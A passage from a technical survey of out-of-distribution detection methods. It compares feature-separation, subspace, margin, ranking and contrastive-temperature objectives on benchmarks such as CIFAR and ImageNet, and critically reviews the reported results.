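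Detection of near outliers improved less. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 fell only from 25.1% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100 images and from 19.6% to 17.7% on Tiny ImageNet.

The vision transformer may have gained little because it lacks spare dimensions. Its standard version, ViT-B/16, has 768 features for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while ResNet-50 has 2,048. This explanation is consistent with a CIFAR-100 test on a narrower network with 64 features for 100 classes, where the full method lowered FPR95 from 46.4% to 44.3% and barely changed AUROC.

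An ablation shows what each feature loss contributes to FPR95:

| Losses added to cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.36 | 37.77 |
| Outlier exposure and clustering | 3.62 | 39.91 |
| Outlier exposure and separation | 2.65 | 33.30 |
| All three | 2.49 | 29.47 |

Clustering alone makes detection slightly worse, which fits the earlier evidence that compact classes don't guarantee better detection. When added to the separation loss, clustering lowers FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by almost four points. Tighter classes may help in that case because they leave the other dimensions clearer for outliers.

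Wu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning reduced the average cosine between unseen outliers and the weight of their predicted class from 0.47 to 0.00003, which is almost perpendicular. On a second measurement, however, the full method barely improved on ordinary outlier exposure. They computed how much of each feature vector lies outside the subspace spanned by the class weights, and compared outliers with familiar images. The gap was 0.13 before fine-tuning, 0.42 after outlier exposure and 0.43 after the full method. By this measure, outlier exposure alone had already moved outliers into other dimensions, even though they seemed to share the classes' subspace in the plots.

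The method tolerates some departure from neural collapse. If some classes are much rarer than others, the weights of the rare classes tend to point in the same direction. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the full method still lowered average FPR95 from 18.9% to 17.7%, although on textures it rose from 18.1% to 24.1%. Wu and colleagues argue that the familiar features remain low-dimensional in this case, and that their loss depends on this property. If the familiar features filled the whole space, no perpendicular directions would be left for the outliers.

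### Cosine against Euclidean distance

To test whether cosine similarity matters, Wu and colleagues replaced the separation loss with the Euclidean term $1/\lVert z-w_c\rVert$ and the clustering loss with $\lVert z_{\text{ID}}-w_y\rVert$. FPR95 rose from 2.49% to 4.63% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.47% to 43.20% on CIFAR-100. Both Euclidean results are worse than those of outlier exposure alone.

This doesn't establish that a perpendicular target is better than other targets. For vectors of length one, distance depends only on cosine, and the Euclidean loss becomes $1/\sqrt{2-2s_c}$. This function is also convex, so if the weights sum to zero, its average is also lowest when every cosine is zero. The losses differ near that point, where the slope of the absolute cosine stays constant until the cosine reaches zero, while the combined push from the Euclidean terms fades as the outlier approaches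 perpendicular.

Wu and colleagues use the inverse because the distance itself could grow without limit, which suggests they may not have scaled the vectors in this experiment. In that case, the network could also lower the loss by lengthening an outlier's features without turning them away from any class. It would be more informative to compare the separation loss with Seifi and colleagues' penalty, which also uses cosines but pushes hardest on the nearest class.

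### Learning the two subspaces

Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, don't use the class weights to define the familiar subspace. Their method, RecOE, learns one subspace for familiar features and another for auxiliary outliers. Each subspace has a matrix $U_j$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular vectors of length one. RecOE scales an input's features to length one and subtracts the average for that subspace's training data, giving $\hat z_j$. The reconstruction error is the part that the subspace can't represent:

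$$E_j(x) = \lVert \hat z_j - U_jU_j^\top \hat z_j\rVert^2, \qquad j\in\{\text{in},\text{aux}\}$$

Training lowers each image's error in its own subspace and raises its error in the other one. It also adds a small penalty when the two subspaces share directions. The detection score is $E_{\text{aux}}(x)-E_{\text{in}}(x)$, which is high when the familiar subspace represents the input better.

The familiar subspace has 64 dimensions on CIFAR-10, but fully collapsed features would need only nine. RecOE can therefore keep within-class variation that the separation loss ignores.

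Shen and colleagues reran several methods under one protocol and reported average FPR95:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis on scaled features, no outliers | 19.56 | 49.54 |
| Outlier exposure | 13.76 | 61.94 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 8.95 | 60.19 |
| RecOE | 4.36 | 36.32 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are higher than Wu and colleagues' own because the auxiliary outliers, training length and some test sets differ. The separation loss again improves on outlier exposure, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 is two points lower (95.4% against 97.5%). On ImageNet, both methods do worse than a Mahalanobis score that uses no outliers.

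RecOE gets most of its large advantage on ImageNet without moving the outliers' embeddings. When Shen and colleagues froze the network and trained only the two subspaces, FPR95 was already 46.8%. The existing features contained much of the information needed to recognise outliers, but a score based mostly on MSP didn't use it. The second subspace adds little, since training and testing with only the familiar one gave an FPR95 of 38.2%, compared with 36.3% for both.

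The training term that raises errors in the wrong subspace is meant to stop once the error reaches a margin, which Shen and colleagues set to 5 on ImageNet. A feature of length one, minus an average of such features, has a squared length of at most 4, so the error never reaches this margin and the term stays active throughout training. On CIFAR-10, where the margin was 0.5, removing the term raised FPR95 from 4.4% to 29.2%.

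RecOE's biggest ImageNet gain was on iNaturalist's plants, where its FPR95 was 7.9%, against 44.3% for the separation loss. The choice of auxiliary outliers may explain part of this result, because they came from a larger version of ImageNet that includes many plants. Shen and colleagues also ran a harder test, with 100 ImageNet classes as familiar and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. RecOE had a lower FPR95 than outlier exposure (63.6% against 69.2%), but its AUROC was five points worse.

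*Let OOD Feature Exploring Vast Predefined Classifiers* fixes directions for both classes and outliers before training. It criticises earlier methods for making outliers perpendicular to the class directions without controlling the rest of the geometry. Its own method spreads outliers over many predefined directions in a separate subspace. Its published FPR95 on ImageNet is 56.5%. In Shen and colleagues' rerun on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 15.1%, slightly worse than ordinary outlier exposure.

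### BootOOD and outliers between the classes

Wang and colleagues argue that perpendicularity is too strict for near outliers. For example, a fox's features should lie between those of cats and dogs, so forcing them to be perpendicular to both classes conflicts with what the network has learned. Their method, BootOOD, instead aims to give outliers shorter feature vectors, and it needs no real outliers.

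Neural collapse explains why length might work. Suppose two class averages have length $m$, measured from the average of all features, and BootOOD mixes them with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The squared length of the mixture is

$$m^2\Big[1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)\Big(1+\frac{1}{C-1}\Big)\Big]$$

With ten classes, an equal mixture of two classes is a third shorter than either class average. Its cosine with each of the two averages is 0.67, far from the 0 of perpendicular vectors.

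BootOOD first trains an ordinary classifier until its features collapse, which takes about 70 epochs on CIFAR-10. It then mixes features from different classes and trains each mixture towards one of four distances from the centre, all shorter than is usual for familiar features. A small extra network predicts which distance applies, and a milder version of the separation loss lowers the mixtures' cosines with the class weights. At test time, BootOOD keeps only the original classifier.

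On near outliers, BootOOD reached an AUROC of 92.4% for CIFAR-10, 83.1% for CIFAR-100 and 84.2% for ImageNet-200. Outlier exposure did better on CIFAR-10, at 94.1%. On ImageNet-200, MSP with an ordinary network reached 83.3%, less than a point lower.

The evidence that length is responsible is mixed. Wang and colleagues used a different score for each dataset, and only the CIFAR-10 result uses feature length. On CIFAR-100, feature length gave an AUROC of 43.1%, worse than guessing, although their plot for that dataset appears to show outliers with clearly shorter features. The printed algorithm also scales each mixture to length one before comparing its distance from the centre with the target, which removes the difference in length that the derivation relies on. It picks the target at random, so the extra network can't learn to predict it. The code may differ from the printed algorithm.

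Removing the distance training lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 4.2%, while removing the cosine penalty lowered it by only 0.7%. The smaller drop isn't strong evidence against perpendicular outliers, because a mixture of two collapsed classes lies in the subspace of the class weights. Unlike a real outlier, it can become perpendicular to those weights only if the familiar features move away from their own weights, which cross-entropy penalizes.

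Wang and colleagues also tested the separation loss, and accuracy on the known classes dropped to 86.1% on CIFAR-10 and 54.4% on CIFAR-100. The drop is probably due to a problem with their rerun. They list the same results under both training without outliers and training with them, and their CIFAR-10 accuracy is below the 95.5% that Wu and colleagues report and the 94.4% that Shen and colleagues got in their rerun.

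## Margin and ranking objectives

Wu and colleagues' separation loss gives every cosine between an outlier and a class the same target, zero. Many other losses set no target and only constrain how one cosine compares with another. Take a photograph of a clock whose embedding has cosine 0.6 with another clock and 0.5 with a cup. A loss could make any of these demands:

- The cosine with the other clock should be high. At 0.6, it is 0.4 short of its maximum.
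- The cosine with the other clock should beat the cosine with the cup by a fixed margin. If the margin is 0.2, it falls 0.1 short.
- The other clock should merely rank above the cup. It already does, so the loss is zero.

Margin and ranking objectives compare similarities for one anchor at a time, but a detector applies a single threshold to all inputs. Suppose one clock has cosine 0.9 with its own class and 0.6 with the nearest other class, while a second clock has 0.5 and 0.2. Both meet a margin of 0.3, but if an out-of-distribution street sign has cosine 0.7 with the clock class, any threshold that accepts the second clock would also accept the sign.

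### The triplet loss

*FaceNet* (2015), a paper on face recognition, introduced the triplet loss. It compares an anchor $a$ with a positive $p$ from the same class and a negative $n$ from another class:

$$\ell_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; \lVert z_a-z_p\rVert^2 - \lVert z_a-z_n\rVert^2 + \alpha\big)$$

For embeddings of length one, the squared distance is $2-2\cos$. Writing $s_p$ and $s_n$ for the anchor's cosines with the positive and the negative, the loss becomes

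$$\ell_{\text{triplet}} = 2\max\Big(0,\; s_n - s_p + \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)$$

A margin of $\alpha$ in squared distance is therefore a margin of $\alpha/2$ in cosine. If $\alpha = 1$ and the positive has a cosine of 0.8, every negative should have a cosine of 0.3 or less. A negative at 0.1 gives zero loss and no gradient, one at 0.5 gives a loss of 0.4, and one at 0.85 gives a loss of 1.1. SupCon's softmax, by contrast, pushes every negative away, with the strongest push on the closest.

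Most triplets in a well-trained network already meet the margin and contribute no gradient, so *FaceNet* stresses choosing hard ones. A common choice is the "semi-hard" negative, which is farther from the anchor than the positive but still within the margin, like the one at 0.5.

The conversion to cosines requires embeddings of length one. Without that constraint, doubling the length of every embedding quadruples every difference between squared distances. A network that ranks the positive above the negative can then meet any margin by lengthening its embeddings, unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, limits their length.

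### Margins between an image and the class directions

Face recognition also produced losses that put the margin between an image and the class weights. They start from a softmax over cosines, like CIDER's compactness loss, and handicap the correct class during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, subtract a margin $m$ from the correct class's cosine:

$$\ell_{\text{CosFace}} = -\log\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

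Here $\theta_j$ is the angle between the image's features and the weight vector of class $j$, $y$ is the correct class, and the scale $s$ is one over the temperature. *ArcFace* (Deng, 2018) adds the margin $m$ to the angle instead, replacing $\cos\theta_y - m$ with $\cos(\theta_y+m)$. An older loss, SphereFace, multiplies the angle by $m$.

Earlier, a training photograph of a clock had cosine 0.1 with nine wrong classes. With $s=10$, a margin changes its loss as follows:

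| Loss | Cosine 0.55 with "clock" | Cosine 0.95 with "clock" |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| CosFace, $m = 0.35$ | 1.46 | 0.059 |
| ArcFace, $m = 0.5$ radians (29 degrees) | 2.46 | 0.026 |

Without a margin, the image with a cosine of 0.55 is already easy to classify, so the loss barely pulls it closer. CosFace's margin makes the pull on its cosine more than eight times as strong (7.7 against 0.9). This has the same effect as multiplying the number of competing classes by $e^{sm}$, which is 33 here. ArcFace's penalty depends on the angle. It lowers the correct cosine by 0.47 for the distant image and 0.27 for the close one, which is more than CosFace's penalty in the first case and less in the second.

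A margin makes each class more compact by pulling distant images closer. *Noisy-ArcMix* (2023), a paper on detecting abnormal sounds, argues that this leaves more space for anomalies absent from training. But it warns that abnormal sounds can end up inside one of these compact classes.

### Angular margins and synthetic outliers

In *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Wahd (2024) tested these losses on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 images and their labels generated the outliers from noise. When given two labels at once, such as "airplane" and "automobile", this model produces an object with features of both. The classifier then learns to make low-confidence predictions on such images.

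The detection score was MSP for the ordinary softmax loss and the largest cosine with a class weight for the others. "Scaled cosine" is the softmax over cosines with a learned scale and no margin. The table gives AUROC against CIFAR-100 and the average over all seven sets of real images:

| Loss | CIFAR-100, no outliers | CIFAR-100, synthetic outliers | Average, no outliers | Average, synthetic outliers |
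|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 91.3 | 91.9 | 94.9 | 96.7 |
| Scaled cosine | 86.9 | 93.4 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| ArcFace | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.0 | 96.3 |
| CosFace | 84.4 | 90.2 | 92.4 | 95.6 |
| SphereFace | 87.4 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 95.0 |

Synthetic outliers improve every average, but no margin loss matches ordinary softmax in any column. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that metric-learning losses do better than softmax. Without synthetic outliers, the margin losses have better averages than softmax only when the averages include two additional test sets of pure noise. On Gaussian noise, softmax reaches 83.7%, while every cosine-based loss reaches at least 99.9%.

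Scaled cosine gains the most from the synthetic outliers against CIFAR-100, although part of that gain may come from a weak baseline. Its network classified 92.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without outliers and 96.8% with them, while the other losses stayed between 95% and 97% in both cases.

Scoring by the largest cosine may also limit how well the margin losses work, because it ignores the length of the features. In *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, Noh, Jeong and Lee trained with a cosine softmax and no margin. On their CIFAR-10 network, feature length alone separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with very little overlap, much better than on a network trained with the ordinary softmax. Their detector divides this length by a Mahalanobis distance, and they report that it performs at least comparably to the best earlier detectors.

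### Margins in language models and machine sounds

The evidence for margins looks better in text. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* fine-tunes language models with a contrastive loss, compares a margin-based version with SupCon, and detects outliers by Mahalanobis distance. It reports near-perfect detection and attributes the improvement to the more compact classes that the margin-based loss produces. Pretraining may explain why the outcome differs from CIFAR-10, since a pretrained model may lose less of the detail needed to recognise outliers when its classes become more compact. Near-perfect scores also make it hard to measure how much better one contrastive loss is than another.

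Wilkinghoff and Kurth (2023), in *Why do Angular Margin Losses work well for Semi-Supervised Anomalous Sound Detection?*, study how to detect faults in factory machines, such as fans and gearboxes, from sound recordings after training only on normal sounds. One approach trains a network to pull the embeddings of all normal recordings towards a fixed centre, but the network can minimise this loss by giving every input the same embedding. Training it to classify the recordings by machine type, operating state and noise conditions prevents this, because a constant embedding can't separate the classes.

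Their theorem connects the two approaches. For an embedding $z$ of class $y$, with fixed class centres $c_k$, softmax probabilities $p_k$ and network weights $w$, the gradient of the cosine softmax loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{s}{2}\sum_k p_k\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\lVert z-c_y\rVert^2-\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2\right)$$

Training therefore pulls each recording towards its own centre and pushes it away from the other centres, most strongly from those it resembles. Despite the paper's title, the theorem is for AdaCos with the margin set to zero. AdaCos is a version that adapts the scale during training.

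The experiments used the same network with different losses. These are average AUROCs on the 2022 data from DCASE, a public sound-detection challenge:

| Training loss | Number of classes | Development set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards centres | 1 | 55.1 | 50.9 |
| Pull towards centres | 7 | 65.0 | 59.3 |
| Pull towards centres | 42 | 76.4 | 66.3 |
| Pull towards centres | 342 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
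| Pull towards centres, plus cross-entropy | 342 | 79.0 | 71.9 |
| AdaCos | 342 | 79.2 | 73.2 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from having more classes. Wilkinghoff and Kurth's explanation is that background noise is similar across classes, so a network trained to tell the classes apart learns to ignore the noise and focus on the machine's sound. With a single class, nothing in training teaches the network to treat a gearbox differently from other sounds in the factory.

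Wilkinghoff and Kurth describe the gain from ensuring an angular margin as slight and not significant. However, they set the margin to zero, so their experiment compares a cosine softmax with a combination of two other losses and doesn't measure the effect of ArcFace's or CosFace's margin.

### Weighting pairs by their cosine

A fixed margin focuses the loss on images that are still far from their class. Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2024) pursue a similar aim in *ReweightOOD* by weighting pairs of images. They argue that a class should fit inside the smallest possible sphere, whose size depends on the class's most distant images. Those images also affect FPR95, because the threshold must be low enough to accept 95% of familiar inputs, including many of the distant ones.

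For a batch of embeddings, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\sum_{i\in\text{different}} e^{w_i s_i/\tau} - \log\sum_{j\in\text{same}} e^{w_j s_j/\tau}$$

The sums run over pairs from different classes and pairs from the same class, and $s$ is a pair's cosine. Each weight $w$ is a sigmoid of a linear function of $s$, so it lies between 0 and 1. Same-class pairs get more weight when their cosine is low, and different-class pairs get more when it is high.

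With all same-class pairs inside one logarithm, the loss would mostly pull together pairs that are already close. The weights $w$ correct this. Without them, at a temperature of 0.1, two same-class pairs with cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 would have softmax shares of 98% and 2%. If $w$ is 0.3 for the close pair and 0.9 for the distant one, the weighted cosines are 0.27 and 0.45, and the distant pair's share rises to 86%.

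On CIFAR-100, Regmi and colleagues report a 38% improvement over SupCon in average FPR95. The margin over their own baseline varied between runs and outlier sets:

| FPR95, mean of three runs | Baseline | ReweightOOD |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 72.6 | 16.8 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.1 | 9.0 |
| LSUN | 46.1 | 24.1 |
| LSUN, resized | 72.0 | 67.2 |
| iSUN | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| Textures | 42.3 | 27.4 |
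| Places365 | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 41.7 |

Half of the 16-point improvement comes from handwritten digits. Without them, the averages are 55.3% and 45.9%. As with CIDER, Places365 scenes become harder to detect. In the paper's ablation, the method averages 38.4%, which is better than the three-run mean by more than one standard deviation (2.6 points).

With a different network, DenseNet, average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 44.3% for SupCon and 31.4% for *ReweightOOD*. On CIFAR-10, it was 12.1% for KNN+ and 10.0% for *ReweightOOD*. None of these averages includes near-OOD images, such as CIFAR-10 images for a network trained on CIFAR-100, where other methods that compact the classes did worst.

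The ImageNet-100 experiment includes near outliers, but its comparison with SupCon is doubtful. SupCon and the baseline have the same listed AUROCs on six of seven outlier sets and the same average, even though their AUROCs on the seventh differ by a full point. One row may be a faulty copy of the other. In any case, the new loss's average of 97.55% is only 0.2 points above the 97.32% listed for both.

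### Ranking by average precision

Average precision measures how well a score ranks the members of a class above everything else. Suppose a network's "clock" output ranks five images in the order clock, clock, cup, clock, chair. For each clock, the precision is its rank among the clocks divided by its rank among all the images. The precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.917 and the loss, one minus that average, is 0.083. If the cup moves to the top, the precisions become 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the loss rises to 0.361. Mistakes near the top therefore increase the loss the most.

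The loss depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. Lowering the cup's score doesn't change the loss until it falls below the third clock's score, so the exact loss has no useful gradient. Genç and colleagues instead turn ranking errors into updates to the differences between scores. They compute the loss for each class in turn, treating all other images as negatives, and add up the results.

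Softmax compares the classes for a single image. Average precision instead ranks different images by their score for a given class, which is closer to detection, where a familiar clock has to score higher than an unfamiliar street sign. But all the images in this ranking come from known classes.

### Four losses under OpenOOD's rules

Genç and colleagues compared average precision, triplet loss, cross-entropy and a prototype loss, using a ResNet-18 and OpenOOD's data. The prototype loss uses Euclidean distances and only a very small extra term for compactness, so it differs considerably from CIDER. The figures are means of five runs:

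| Training set | Loss | Accuracy on known classes | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95 | 88.23 | 90.98 |
| | Prototype | 95.06 | 87.87 | 91.28 |
| | Triplet | 93.56 | 88.85 | 92.25 |
| | Average precision | 94.93 | 88.80 | 92.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10 | 80.94 | 80.46 |
| | Prototype | 78.18 | 79.95 | 79.85 |
| | Triplet | 69.00 | 76.95 | 80.50 |
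| | Average precision | 77.21 | 79.32 | 77.68 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66 | 83.54 | 91.16 |
| | Prototype | 86.07 | 80.78 | 89.73 |
| | Triplet | 68.12 | 74.44 | 84.70 |
| | Average precision | 86.71 | 82.47 | 90.54 |

On CIFAR-10, triplet loss and average precision beat cross-entropy by about 0.6 points on near outliers and 1.3 on far ones. On datasets with more classes, these advantages disappear, apart from a negligible lead for triplet loss on CIFAR-100's far outliers. On ImageNet-200, triplet loss is nine points worse than cross-entropy on near outliers, and its accuracy on the known classes is more than 18 points lower.

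Genç and colleagues suspect that informative triplets become harder to form as the number of classes grows. The batch sizes make this plausible. An anchor has about 13 other images from its class in a random batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, but only 1.3 on average, and often none, in a random batch of 256 ImageNet-200 images.

The detection score differed between losses, which may also have affected the results. Triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training image, although Sun and colleagues recommend a more distant neighbour. Cross-entropy and average precision used the entropy of the predicted probabilities, and the prototype loss used either entropy or MSP. The study left out SupCon, so it doesn't show how ranking or margin objectives compare with supervised contrastive training.

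### Ranking familiar pairs above pairs with outliers

None of the losses in that comparison trains on outliers. A loss could instead demand that a clock be closer to other clocks than to an auxiliary outlier. In cosine terms, the triplet version for a clock $i$, another clock $p$ and an outlier $o$ is

$$\max\big(0,\; s_{io}-s_{ip}+m\big)$$

With $m=0$, this objective requires only the correct order. Genç and colleagues note that average precision could also rank familiar images above outliers, but say that detection researchers use it less often than standard classification losses.

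PASCL's contrastive loss softly enforces the same requirement, because it falls when an image's similarity to its own class rises relative to its similarity to the outliers. Unlike the triplet loss, it still produces a small gradient for outliers that already rank far below the positives.

A perfect score on this triplet loss wouldn't guarantee perfect detection. If one clock has cosine 0.9 with other clocks and 0.6 with a street sign, and a second clock has 0.5 and 0.2, both triplets are ordered correctly. But any single cosine threshold low enough to accept the second clock's match with other clocks at 0.5 would also accept the first clock's match with the street sign at 0.6. To raise AUROC directly, a loss would have to compare detection scores across different inputs.

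### Learning an order of classes

*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) ranks the classes for a given image, whereas average precision ranks the images for a given class. For familiar images of clocks, a classifier might always give its highest output to "clock", then "cup", then "chair". An image of a street sign might also get "clock" as its top class, but it is less likely to follow the rest of that order.

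1. Take an ordinary trained classifier and record, for images it correctly calls clocks, how often each class occupies each place in the ranking.
2. Choose one fixed order for clocks, using each class at most once, that agrees best with these records. Repeat for every class.
3. Train the network with cross-entropy plus a loss that rewards the whole order.
4. At test time, penalise departures from the order expected for the predicted class and from that class's usual logits.

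The ordering loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by choosing first place, then second place from what remains, and so on. If $a_{\pi_i}$ is the logit of the class that belongs in place $i$, the probability of the correct order of $K$ classes is

$$P(\pi) = \prod_{i=0}^{K-1}\frac{e^{a_{\pi_i}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K-1}e^{a_{\pi_j}}}$$

and the loss is $-\log P(\pi)$. With three classes and logits of 4 for "clock", 2 for "cup" and 1 for "chair", the loss is 0.48. Swapping the logits for "cup" and "chair" raises it to 1.48, while cross-entropy stays at 0.17 because the probability of "clock" hasn't changed.

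The paper's headline result is a 4.3% relative reduction in FPR95 on near outliers, from 52.30% with outlier exposure to 50.05%, on OpenOOD's ImageNet-200 (called Tiny ImageNet in the paper). Near-OOD AUROC rises from 84.8% to 85.3%. Outlier exposure is still far better on near outliers for the smaller datasets, with AUROCs of 94.8% against 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and 88.3% against 80.7% on CIFAR-100.

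RankOOD trains without outliers, but Denipitiyage and colleagues fit the weights in its detection score on validation data to separate familiar images from outliers. The training seems to matter more than the score, at least for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. On that task, MSP had an FPR95 of 24.2% with an ordinary network and about 15.2% with a RankOOD-trained one. Replacing MSP with the ranking score lowered the rate further, to 12.2%.

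Longer training could account for some of the improvement. RankOOD's networks started from pretrained models and trained for 500 epochs on CIFAR and 300 on ImageNet-200, whereas OpenOOD's standard schedule is 100 and 90 epochs, respectively. Comparing them with a cross-entropy network trained for the same number of extra epochs would show how much of the improvement comes from learning the order.

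## What the temperature does

A triplet loss ignores a negative once it is far enough behind the positive. A contrastive loss never ignores one completely, but its temperature $\tau$ determines how much of the push goes to the closest negatives. In the example used for the SimCLR loss, the anchor has a positive at cosine 0.9 and negatives at 0.5 and 0.1. The nearer negative's share of the push is

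$$r = \frac{e^{0.5/\tau}}{e^{0.5/\tau}+e^{0.1/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4/\tau}}$$

The share depends only on the gap between the two cosines, 0.4, divided by the temperature.

| Temperature | Share of nearer negative | Share of farther negative | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 40% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0.18 |
| 0.07 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.05 |

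The total push also shrinks at low temperatures, because the positive's lead is already large compared with $\tau$. If a negative has a higher cosine than the positive, the push instead grows as the temperature falls. For example, a single negative at cosine 0.95 gets a push of 1.05 at a temperature of 0.5 and 6.2 at 0.1.

In *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, Wang and Liu derive the limits of the loss at extreme temperatures. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss becomes a triplet loss with no margin, which acts only on the nearest negative, and only if that negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is. As $\tau$ approaches infinity, the loss pushes all negatives away equally.

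Networks trained with the zero-temperature loss learned nothing useful. At the other extreme, where the loss pushes all negatives away equally, a linear classifier on the CIFAR-10 features reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 83.3% at a temperature of 0.3. But when Wang and Liu applied equal pushes only to each anchor's 4,095 nearest negatives, accuracy rose to 84.8%. This suggests that the temperature helps mainly by concentrating the loss on close negatives.

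### Temperature and concentration

In the von Mises–Fisher (vMF) model behind CIDER and PALM, the temperature is the inverse of the concentration, $\tau = 1/\kappa$. A temperature of 0.1 means $\kappa = 10$, and 0.5 means $\kappa = 2$, so a lower temperature corresponds to tighter classes in the model.

It doesn't follow that a lower temperature produces tighter classes. Suppose a training photograph of a clock has cosine 0.1 with nine wrong prototypes. CIDER's compactness loss pulls it towards the clock prototype with these strengths:

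| Temperature | Cosine 0.55 with "clock" | Cosine 0.95 with "clock" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 1.24 |

At the lower temperature, which assumes tight classes, a cosine of 0.95 against 0.1 is overwhelming evidence for "clock", and almost no loss remains. At the higher temperature the evidence is weaker, so training keeps pulling the image toward its class. Wang and Liu observed something similar in training without labels, where the two views of an image ended up with cosines closer to 1 at higher temperatures.

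After training, the embeddings can be much more concentrated than $\kappa$ implies. In 128 dimensions, members of a vMF class with $\kappa = 10$ have an average cosine of only about 0.08 with their prototype. The CIFAR-10 test images that Ming and colleagues measured averaged about 0.93, which would need a $\kappa$ of roughly 900. The loss does not force $\kappa$ to match the actual concentration, because it only compares classes with one another and the normalising factor $Z(\kappa)$ cancels.

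### The trade-off between separation and whole classes

In SimCLR, the closest negatives to an image of a cup are often images of other cups. At a low temperature, the loss mostly pushes the image away from these close negatives, which separates near neighbours but can break up the class. A high temperature leaves the cups together but separates them less from similar objects, such as bowls.

Wang and Liu measured both effects in networks trained without labels on CIFAR-100. "Evenness" below is Wang and Isola's uniformity measure with its sign reversed, so higher means a more even spread:

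| Temperature | Average cosine within a class | Evenness | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 3.86 | 51.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 3.60 | 56.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 3.18 | 51.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.34 | 2.96 | 48.3% |

On all four datasets, accuracy peaked at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes the same dilemma and proposes adapting the temperature during training instead of keeping it constant.

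These experiments measured classification, not OOD detection, but both failures could plausibly hurt a detector. If cups scatter over the sphere, an unusual cup may be no closer to its neighbours than a street sign is. If cups and bowls overlap, an unfamiliar kind of container may be embedded among them.

Labels change the trade-off because SupCon treats other cups as positives. In the earlier case where the view at cosine 0.5 is another cup, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the push on the positive at 0.9 from 0.21 to 4.8 and the pull on the positive at 0.5 from 0.46 to 4.8. The push on the negative at 0.1 falls from 0.24 to 0.003. Nearly all the gradient then evens out distances within the class, and the negative has little effect until it comes closer. A low temperature is therefore less likely to scatter a class under SupCon than under SimCLR.

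### Temperature and detection results

The clearest measurements come from Lu and colleagues, who varied the temperature of PALM's main loss on CIFAR-100. The averages cover five outlier sets:

| Temperature | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.7 | 87.5 |
| 0.1 | 28.0 | 93.8 |
| 0.2 | 52.9 | 84.7 |
| 0.3 | 76.8 | 75.2 |

Halving or doubling the temperature raises FPR95 by more than 20 points. This increase is larger than both the standard deviation between PALM's training runs (3.9 points) and PALM's advantage over CIDER (15 points, with both averaged over three runs). If only one of two losses has a well-chosen temperature, the temperature could therefore determine which loss scores better.

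Ming and colleagues also varied CIDER's temperature on CIFAR-100, averaging results over five outlier sets, and concluded that a "relatively small" temperature works better. This is compatible with PALM's best value of 0.1, but it doesn't show whether CIDER also gets worse at 0.05.

Tack and colleagues reached a different conclusion for supervised contrastive training. They compared a temperature of 0.5 with 0.07, the value recommended for SupCon, and found 0.5 better. They give no scores and don't say whether "better" refers to detection or classification. The finding is unexpected given PALM's results, which are already much worse at 0.3 than at 0.05.

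The printed form of CSI's loss may explain this. It sums over positives inside the logarithm, which weakens the pull on distant positives, and a low temperature weakens it much further. If two positives have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 and a negative has 0.1, the pull on the distant positive is 0.04 at a temperature of 0.5 and less than a millionth at 0.07. SupCon puts the sum outside the logarithm and would still pull that positive strongly, so a temperature that suits one loss may not suit the other.

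The number of classes may matter too. Consider an ideal image with cosine 1 to its own prototype and 0 to all the others. For softmax to give the correct class more than half the probability, the temperature must be below

$$\tau < \frac{1}{\ln(C-1)}$$

This temperature limit is 0.46 for ten classes, 0.22 for a hundred and 0.14 for a thousand. Above it, even the ideal image has a large loss, so training keeps compressing classes that are already compact. On a hundred classes, PALM's detection collapses as the temperature rises from 0.1 to 0.3, which fits this calculation, although one dataset isn't enough to establish the cause. Tack and colleagues worked with 10 and 30 classes, or 40 and 120 when they combined classes with rotations.

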